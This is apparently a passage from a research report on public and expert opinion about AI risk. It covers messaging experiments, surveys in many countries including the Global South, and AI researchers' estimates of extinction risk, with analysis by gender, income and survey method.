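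The critics' argument is also partly about institutions, which these experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first two studies to rank risks, which is closer to the choices institutions face, but they used the ratings to test for distraction.

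Their results also bear on the suspicion, which Meyer and Ball share, that prominent warnings created the public's fear. Five headlines raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so warnings clearly can have an effect. But the effect was modest, and it may not have lasted, since participants answered in the same survey that showed them the headlines.

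Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no results by gender, race or income, so it can't show, for example, whether the extinction headlines affected men more than women. They balanced the samples by gender and made the data public, so other researchers may be able to find out.

### A contest between messages

Raising people's concern is easier than getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels in October 2025.

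The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message came up about three times per person, and it scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

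Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Young adults were also the most likely to choose AI as a cause of extinction in YouGov's August 2025 poll.

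Women responded especially well to messages about children, and Trump voters to those about weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues don't discuss race or income in these results, so the test can't show whether affluent white men are an exception. The test suggests that warning of extinction is a poor way to rally most of the public, which is consistent with polls in which hardly anyone ranks AI as the country's top problem.

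The scores are relative, so they don't show that the extinction messages failed. Even if all six themes made people more willing to act, one would still rank last. With three messages per theme, a single bad one can also lower the average. A message about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as best and worst about equally often.

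Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and the others are at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last. But the result also supports their proposed strategy of campaigning on everyday harms to win rules, such as safety tests before release, that would guard against catastrophes too.

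They suggest that extinction messages do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond poorly to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. They also suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to keep thinking about a mortal threat. If so, people who join campaigns against extinction may differ from the public more in temperament than in how dangerous they think AI is.

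Money and education may also affect who joins. In a separate survey of the United States and four European countries, Seismic looked for groups who were both concerned about AI and likely to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend approaching two of these groups first, one highly educated and the other more affluent than average. A campaign that followed this advice could easily end up with members who are better off than the worried public as a whole, because it would recruit from the people who already vote, protest and sign petitions.

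### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Many of the best-known people who warn of AI catastrophe are white men. Some listeners may have concluded that the issue is not for people like them, and might take the same warning more seriously from a woman or a Black scientist. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the wording of the messages, but neither team varied the speaker's race or gender.

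In the polls, women worry at least as much as men, but this is only indirect evidence that male messengers haven't put them off, because we can't observe how much women would have worried had they heard the warnings from other women. The theory of identity-protective cognition suggests that shared values matter more than shared appearance. If so, a conservative businesswoman might persuade conservative men better than a liberal man could.

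A direct test of whether women and men respond differently to a speaker's gender would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary the speaker's name and photograph. It would need a large sample. With $N$ people split equally among the four combinations of reader and speaker gender, the standard error of the difference between women's and men's responses to the change of speaker is $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's answers. The standard error of the average effect of the speaker's gender is half as large, so estimating the difference with the same precision takes four times as many people.

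Researchers would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three experiments combined. Differences by race would be even harder to detect, since a representative sample of 12,500 American adults would include only about 1,500 Black respondents.

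## Surveys across countries, including the Global South

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from North America and Europe, so it can't show whether worry about AI is mainly a Western concern. Payal Arora, one of the critics who say it is, calls pessimism about technology a luxury that people in Brazilian favelas or Indian classrooms don't have. Large international surveys can test this claim for general concern about AI, but pollsters have asked far fewer people outside the West about catastrophe.

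### Concern about AI in 25 countries

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports medians of 34% more concerned and 16% more excited. The table shows percentages for 13 of the countries. The last column is the share of adults who had heard or read at least a little about AI.

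| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 95 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 | 91 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 69 |
| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 7 | 72 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 | 54 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 48 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 2 | 91 |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 10 | 61 |
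| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 96 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 89 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 61 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 46 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 78 |

Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans and Italians, while South Koreans, who live in a rich country, were the least concerned. Kenya, Sweden, South Africa and Germany were within two points of one another. Across the 25 countries, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 31% in the nine middle-income countries and 36% in the 16 rich ones. Shares varied much more within each group, from 19% to 48% in the middle-income countries and from 16% to 50% in the rich ones. Among Western countries, YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a divide in all 17 areas surveyed.

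In all nine middle-income countries, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited, although in India the margin was only three points. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited. Arora is right that Indians and Nigerians were less gloomy than Americans, but her phrase "excitement, not fear" doesn't fit these results.

India's figure is low partly because about a quarter of Indians didn't answer the question. Among people who answered, 26% of Indians and 30% of Nigerians were mainly concerned, compared with 29% of Germans and 51% of Americans. South Korea's figure is low because most South Koreans chose the middle answer, so few were mainly excited either.

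Some of the people who did answer knew almost nothing about AI. In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard nothing about it, yet 91% answered the question about concern. Even if the 9% who didn't answer had all heard nothing about AI, at least 40% of Kenyan adults must have answered without having heard of it. The same calculation gives at least 38% in Indonesia. Those answers may reflect a general attitude to new technology, or a wish to help the interviewer.

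Small differences in the ranking are also unreliable. In poorer countries, interviewers usually visit people at home, and to save on travel they interview several households in the same neighbourhood. Neighbours tend to have similar opinions, so ten of them provide less information than ten people from all over the country. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives the standard correction for this. The variance of an estimate rises by a factor of

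$$1+(c-1)\rho$$

where $c$ is the number of interviews in each neighbourhood and $\rho$ measures how alike neighbours' answers are. With ten interviews and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so margins of error are √1.9, or 1.38, times as wide. For two countries with 1,000 interviews each and about 30% of people concerned, the margin on the difference would be about 5.5 points. By that standard, nobody can tell whether Indonesians, Kenyans or South Africans were the most concerned.

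### Trust and differences within countries

In the 1994 American study of 25 hazards, people who trusted government and industry tended to rate risks lower. Countries show a similar pattern for AI. Pew also asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% did, and in Israel 72%, compared with 44% in the United States, 37% in Italy, 36% in Brazil and 22% in Greece. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between the share who trusted their country to regulate AI and the share who were mainly concerned about it is about −0.5, calculated from Pew's published figures. The exceptions include Japan, where trust and concern were both low, and Australia, where both were high.

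The same link appears among individuals. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their government to regulate it. Trust could reduce people's concern about AI, or people who like AI could worry less about who regulates it.

Nationality is a poor guide to what one person thinks about AI. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) used 2024 data from 29 countries on attitudes toward three uses of AI, and found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation. The rest was among people in the same country.

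A calculation shows how little that is. Take two countries, one of them a standard deviation more worried than the average country and the other a standard deviation less. If attitudes follow a bell curve and a share $r$ of the variation lies between countries, the chance that a random person from the first country is more worried than a random person from the second is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1-r}}\right)$$

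where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r$ at 0.06, the chance is 64%, compared with 50% if the countries were identical.

Answers also varied by use. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing surgery. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars, but close to average on surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were relatively comfortable with both driverless cars and robot surgery. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions, which suggests that worry about AI is not confined to rich Western countries.

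### How a question about thinking machines changed the ranking

In the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, interviewers described AI in terms closer to the stories about catastrophe, as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". They asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country in the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) covers 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Worldwide, 39% expected AI to mostly help, 28% expected it to mostly harm, and 30% had no opinion or didn't know.

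On this question, people in the poorest regions were the most pessimistic. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected AI to mostly harm people and 22% expected it to mostly help. The share expecting mostly harm was 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. Harm was also the more common answer in the other three African regions. In Eastern Asia, 13% expected harm and 57% expected help. Europeans were mostly optimistic too. In Germany, for example, 59% expected help and 20% expected harm. Americans were almost evenly divided.

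In the 2019 poll, concern was highest in a different region, but the results gave the critics no more support. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) describes an analysis by Oxford researchers that found concern highest in Latin America and the Caribbean and lowest in East Asia.

Kenya and Germany were nearly 40 points apart in the World Risk Poll, but only two points apart in Pew's survey four years later. Part of the difference between the surveys may reflect a real change in opinion. The World Risk Poll interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few people anywhere had knowingly talked to an AI system. Since then, Kenyans may have found AI useful, and Germans may have begun to worry about their jobs.

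But the questions also differed. The 2021 question was about thinking machines affecting a whole country over 20 years, which sounds more alarming than Pew's 2025 question about AI in daily life, especially to someone who has never used AI. Pew also offered a middle answer. Counting only people who took a side reduces that problem. On that basis, 25% of Germans expected harm in 2021 and 63% were mainly concerned in 2025, while the Kenyan figures were at least 70% and 65%. Most of the convergence therefore comes from Germany.

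Two 37-country surveys, published within a week of each other in September 2026, show how much the choice of question matters. Pew found widespread pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup found that optimism outweighed concern, although worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of Gallup's countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The two findings are compatible, because someone can enjoy using AI and also expect it to destroy jobs.

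Unfamiliarity with AI probably explains some of the pessimism about it that the World Risk Poll found in Africa. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. In 2021, only 29% of people in Eastern Africa had used the internet in the past month.

Religious people were also more pessimistic. Among those who called religion an important part of their daily lives, 34% expected harm from AI and 32% expected help, compared with 21% and 48% among everyone else. Schooling and internet access don't fully explain the difference. Among people with both a post-secondary education and internet access, 47% of religious people expected AI to mostly help, compared with 64% of the others. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that the idea of artificial intelligence makes many people uneasy for theological reasons. That would be a reason to fear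 thinking machines in particular, and it has little to do with wealth or being Western.

### Women, men and disadvantaged groups

In the World Risk Poll, 29% of women and 27% of men expected AI to mostly harm people in their country. The gap is small partly because women more often had no opinion. Among people who chose either harm or help, 45% of women and 39% of men chose harm. Roupakia's *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* reports that men in that region were also more optimistic, with 36% of men and 30% of women expecting AI to mostly benefit people.

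Pew found larger differences in some countries. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In about half of the 25 countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned. Age often made more difference than gender or education. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35, and in Brazil the figures were 60% and 32%.

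In the World Risk Poll, people in low- and lower-middle-income countries were more likely than people in richer countries to say AI would mostly do harm, Lloyd's Register Foundation reports. Within rich countries, people who had low incomes or had experienced discrimination were warier of threats such as biased decisions by AI or the misuse of their personal data. We would expect the opposite pattern if AI worried mainly privileged people.

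The results on discrimination are less consistent. Worldwide, 35% of people who had experienced discrimination because of their race, nationality, skin colour or sex expected AI to help, and 35% expected it to harm. Among other people, the figures were 33% and 32%, so the main difference was that fewer of the others had an opinion. But in 16 countries, people who had experienced discrimination were at least 10 points more likely than others to expect harm. They included South Africa, Mexico and Turkey, as well as Norway, Denmark and Sweden, where optimism about AI was otherwise among the highest in the world.

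In the three Scandinavian countries, discrimination by race, nationality or skin colour accounted for more of the difference than discrimination by sex. This result, like the earlier Swedish survey of risk perception, is consistent with the theory that people with less power see more danger, though neither survey asked about catastrophe.

### Who answers the surveys

Many international surveys of AI recruit people online, which in poorer countries can leave out most of the population. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. More than 80% of the employees in their Nigerian and Indian samples used AI regularly at work, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But when Pew interviewed people in their homes in 2025, only 61% of Nigerian adults and 46% of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI. Stanford HAI warns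 that the Nigerian respondents in the online survey were unusually urban and educated.

People in emerging economies in this survey trusted AI more and felt more positive about it than people in rich ones. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that the difference remained after controlling for age and education, so it is less likely that young graduates alone produced the result. But the adjustment only compares people who are online, so it can't show what people without internet access think.

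The AI Index also draws on an annual Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Overall, 52% agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 59% thought that such products had more benefits than drawbacks. North Americans and Europeans were generally the most nervous and least excited, while people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more excited than nervous. However, the Philippines ranked highest for concern in the 29-country study, which suggests that Southeast Asia is not uniformly optimistic.

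Nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country in the Ipsos survey, by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Yet India is often cited as a country that is relaxed about it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier polls, names China and India as places where people are often more positive.

The rise is unlikely to come from Indians becoming readier to agree with survey statements. People in some countries agree with almost any statement more readily than people elsewhere, so a country where 80% say AI makes them nervous and 80% say it excites them is not necessarily more worried than one where both figures are 50%. But a greater readiness to agree should have raised both figures in India, where nervousness rose by 14 points and excitement by only 2.

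A 2026 survey also reached an online-savvy group, young adults in Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with Britain for comparison. The charity Restless Development ran it with researchers at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge, who described the results in the South African technology magazine Stuff. Two-thirds of the 1,864 respondents, who were aged 18 to 35, used AI every day. In Kenya, for example, about half of all adults had heard nothing about AI a year earlier, so these respondents were probably much better connected than most people their age.

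They were generally more optimistic than their Western peers about AI's effect on their work and social lives, and nearly 80% expected it to improve education. But in each country, between 32% and 50% were concerned about its effect on their future income. People who used AI more often were also more worried about most of its risks, especially who owned their data and how much power AI companies had. In most of the ten poorer countries, young women were more concerned than young men. With about 170 respondents per country, the margin of error on the gap between the sexes in any one country would be about 15 points even for a random sample, so only the overall pattern is very informative.

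Respondents in Zimbabwe and Uganda complained that AI tools were poor at Shona and Luganda, and some worried that this would make their languages more marginal. A questionnaire written in California or London would probably not list this fear as an answer, which could make African respondents look less worried than they are.

Translation can cause similar problems. "Concerned" and "worried" are hard to tell apart even in English, and a translator who picks a stronger word for one language can create a difference between countries' results. For the 2025 World Risk Poll, translators put the questionnaire into more than 130 languages, and a separate reviewer checked each version. Gallup also tested new questions in 90 long interviews in eight countries, including Nigeria, India and Indonesia, to learn whether people understood them as intended. Few polls about AI are checked this thoroughly.

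Samples in rich countries can also be unrepresentative, because few people agree to take part. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, the median response rate in the 2025 World Risk Poll was 72% in Eastern Africa and 65% in Southern Asia, but 12% in Northern America and 3% in Northern and Western Europe. The few who respond may be unusually interested in risk. A face-to-face survey in Tanzania may well be more representative than a telephone survey in Germany. In China, the poll relied on volunteers from online panels, so those results need the same caution as any other opt-in poll.

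### From general concern to a "significant threat"

In August 2024, a poll for The Elders asked people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Elders is a group of former political leaders, founded by Nelson Mandela, that campaigns on all four dangers. Its *Existential threats* reports that 60% of respondents saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. The stated total sample was 10,659, but the country counts add up to 10,452.

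The Elders do not break the 60% down by country, but Americans alone can't account for it. Each country supplied about a fifth of the respondents, so even if every American had called AI a significant threat, about 50% of respondents in the other four countries must have done the same. If half of the Americans had, the figure for the other four would be about 62%. This calculation weights all respondents equally and gives only an average for the four countries, so one of them could be well below it.

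Respondents could have meant many things by "significant threat". In the same poll, 81% worried about automation destroying jobs and 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI. Since 60% called AI a significant threat, at least 41% of respondents must have both said this and worried about jobs, which is more than two-thirds of those who saw a significant threat. Some of them may have feared extinction too, but the question doesn't distinguish them from people who feared only unemployment. Of all respondents, 29% said they had little or no knowledge of AI's risks.

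A 2026 poll by Public First, a British research firm, came closer to measuring fear of losing control of AI. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including seven emerging economies (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

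That is far more than the few per cent of Americans who call AI one of their country's biggest problems, but respondents here were looking five years ahead and could name several concerns. Someone who lists "AI development" may be thinking of jobs rather than loss of control over AI.

Public First's respondents in rich countries were generally the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion, followed by France, Britain and Germany, while Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* likewise describes respondents in Asia and in emerging markets as far more optimistic. This pattern is the best support for Arora in any of these surveys.

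Such rankings can differ sharply between polls. Brazilians were among the most hopeful in Public First's poll but among the most concerned in Pew's. Opinion may have changed between early 2025 and 2026, or the two polls may have reached different kinds of Brazilians. People can also be concerned about AI in their own daily lives and still believe that society will benefit from it. GZERO Media reports the ranking of concerns and the fear of losing control only for all 15 countries combined, so we can't tell from either whether Nigerians or Canadians fear losing control more.

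### Extinction and loss of control outside the West

Questions about extinction are rare in polls about AI and come from very few countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* collects 1,785 poll questions about AI from 50 countries and groups similar ones. Its two groups on extinction contain eight questions, three from a single country and five from two countries. By contrast, pollsters have asked about jobs, trust and regulation in dozens of countries. Other polls may have asked about extinction in questions that don't fit these two groups.

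The more direct evidence from outside the West comes from two studies, neither of which used a random sample of any country. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, people in poorer regions brought up existential risk less often than those elsewhere. That favours the critics, but it doesn't show whether those users would express worry if asked. Uğur and Dursun, who work at a Turkish university, found a moderate fear of an AI revolt among their respondents.

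The results on general concern can't fill this gap, since Black Americans were less negative about AI than White Americans but more often very concerned about extinction. Nigerians who are hopeful about AI may also fear that it will escape human control, or they may be hopeful because they have never thought about that risk. The World Risk Poll gives some reason to take the first explanation seriously, since people in several African countries were very pessimistic when the question mentioned machines that make their own decisions.

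How much worry would there have to be outside the West for the critics' picture to fail? The answer is surprisingly little, because most people live there. Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have about a seventh of the world's population. If a share $w$ of their people worry about extinction from AI, then most of the world's worriers live elsewhere as long as the share elsewhere is above

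$$\frac{w \times 1/7}{6/7}=\frac{w}{6}$$

The 45% of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned in April 2026 may be a high estimate for the West as a whole. Even so, it gives a threshold of only 7.5%. In a country like Kenya, where about half of adults had heard of AI in 2025, roughly one in six of those who had heard of it would have to worry to reach that threshold. Nobody has measured the share who worry across Africa, Asia and Latin America by asking a representative sample about extinction. Interviewing 1,000 adults in each of a few large countries, in their homes and with YouGov's wording, would be enough to tell whether the share is closer to 5% or to 40%.

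## Surveys of AI researchers

Pollsters have rarely asked people outside the West about extinction from AI, but AI researchers in dozens of countries have answered questions about it. Most of these researchers are men with advanced degrees, so they fit critics' description of who worries about AI catastrophe better than the public does. If the worry is concentrated among affluent Western men, it should be common among AI researchers, and most common among the men and Westerners in the field.

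The three largest surveys covered here took place in 2023 and 2024. AI has become far more capable since then, and researchers may have changed their minds.

### The worry researchers name first

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London, collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 it emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, offering no payment. About 5.3% completed the survey (the published response rate of 7.6% also counts people who started but didn't finish). The team analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered the open question.

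The team tried sorting these answers with software, found the results unhelpful and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers. The team revised these to 51 and put each answer in up to three of them. The table shows the four most common worries and some others relevant to this report.

| Main worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
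| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Jobs | 7.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0 |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6 |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0 |

Existential risk came 16th, with about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to AI safety's attention to speculative, long-term dangers.

The 3% depends on how the coders sorted answers into categories. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, but they give no combined figure for worries about losing control of AI. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%, which is a maximum because one answer can be in several categories. Some of those answers were not about catastrophe (one person under "advanced AI" just found it the most interesting topic), but a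 worry about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" clearly was. The share whose main worry was an AI catastrophe is therefore probably between 3% and 12%. It could be a little higher if some of the people who wrote about malicious use were thinking of engineered viruses.

Karanam, the team's main coder, accepts part of this. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment. She still thinks such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns, and even the 12% figure supports her view.

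The respondents were 81% men and 18% women, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. They named 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%). About 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries, mostly China and India. The questionnaire was only in English, which probably kept some researchers out. O'Donovan and colleagues also expect some self-selection, because people who like answering such questions may not be typical. But they point out that a similar survey of AI scientists had an 8% response rate.

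Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). O’Donovan and colleagues tested for gender differences but give no figures by gender for existential risk. About 670 women answered, so a gap of more than about 1.5 percentage points would have passed their significance test. The lack of any reported gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that men and women named existential risk about equally often. There is no regional breakdown either. Karanam reports that the 3% was much the same in universities and companies.

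### The probability of extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of the people it reached did so. Each respondent answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

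| Cause of the outcome | Respondents | Median (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10 | 19.4 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In the 2022 survey, which included the first two questions, the medians were the same.

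Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates, as in one of YouGov's 2023 polls. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way those advances could cause extinction. The gap between the means is too large to put down to chance. Grace and colleagues warn that wording can matter far more than this. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Someone who answers "5%" may mean only that extinction is unlikely but that they can't rule it out.

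Several researchers criticized the survey's framing in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume people will one day build machines that outperform humans at every task, which would make almost any answer sound alarming. This criticism is fair for one question, which asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity and produced a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the three questions about extinction made no such assumption, and their median answers were at least as high.

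Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The questions were vague, as he says, but more specific ones would not necessarily have produced lower figures, since the question that named a cause produced the highest figures.

Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Grace told Scientific American that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She added that she had written up the case against expecting extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the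 survey's methods.

Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that it attracted junior people who get less email. The data support her suspicion about seniority. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of people who did and didn't respond, and found that those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Women were 66% as likely, people in industry 61%, and people in Asia 84%.

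These imbalances probably had little effect on the overall result. Women were about a tenth of respondents and would have been about 15% if they had responded at the same rate as men. Even if women's estimates averaged 10 points lower than men's, correcting for this would lower the overall mean by only half a point. This check covers only traits that Grace and colleagues could look up, so it can't show whether people who fear AI were more likely to respond. But the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

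AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. In October 2025, Grace described its results as "coming soon".

### How one field can give both answers

A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name something else as the main worry, such as misinformation, which is already here and which she may think is nearly certain to get worse. O'Donovan and colleagues recorded only each person's main worry, while Grace and colleagues recorded how likely people thought one particular outcome was, wherever it ranked among their worries.

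In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Respondents thus gave extinction a median probability of 5% and also had much the same everyday worries as the researchers in the UCL survey.

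The difference in the questions is enough to explain the two surveys' different results. In the AI Impacts survey, about one in ten respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 25% or more. If a third of those people, and nobody else, named extinction as their main worry in response to an open question, the result would be about 3%. The surveys also drew on somewhat different groups, since many people post papers on arXiv without publishing at a top conference.

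Similarly, few of the American voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely listed AI among their top two issues.

Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but still see some chance of catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey.

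O'Donovan and colleagues go too far in concluding from the open answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. A person's main worry today is weak evidence of what they expect AI to become, and 51% of the same researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while only 24% disagreed. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind.

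### Men and women among American experts

Gender differences show up much more clearly in general attitudes to AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew Research Center recruited the experts from a list of 8,377 authors and speakers at 21 conferences, including the ethics conferences that Mitchell had said were missing from the AI Impacts survey. About 12% of those listed responded between August and October 2024.

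The experts were far more positive about AI than the public was. Over 20 years, 56% of experts expected it to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public. The question closest to catastrophe was whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" in that time. Among experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 35% of the public, and 46% thought it unlikely, compared with 18%. "Major harm" could mean much less than extinction, but if it were mainly experts who feared AI, we would expect them to rate such harm as more likely than the public did.

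The table gives the answers of men and women, in percentages.

| | Expert men | Expert women | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the country positively | 63 | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| More excited than concerned | 53 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| More concerned than excited | 11 | 24 | 46 | 55 |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 81 | 64 | 31 | 18 |
| Could one day trust AI with important decisions | 58 | 30 | 18 | 9 |

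On the first question, the gap between men and women is 27 points among experts and 10 among the public. The experts' gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the small number of women surveyed doesn't explain it. Training in AI evidently doesn't bring men's and women's views together. The women were also more worried than the men about bias, inaccurate information and misuse of data, but about equally worried about job losses. McClain and colleagues don't report the answers on "major harm" by gender.

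This pattern resembles the white male effect, in that the men in a powerful industry are the most relaxed about it. One Black expert similarly told Pew that the people "really investing and excited about these technologies" were mainly straight white men or men of colour. Her description differs from that of the critics, who typically portray insiders as afraid of AI.

The experts were also less white than the critics describe the field. Half were Asian, 32% White, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black, and 74% were men. If the share of men was the same among the White experts, White men made up about a quarter of the total. McClain and colleagues warn that these figures describe only the people who responded, who may differ from the AI workforce. They could not report opinions by race because only about 20 of the experts were Black and 50 Hispanic.

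Pew also asked how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account. The percentages who answered "very well" or "somewhat well" were as follows.

| Whose views | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75 | 42 |
| Women | 44 | 27 |
| White adults | 73 | 40 |
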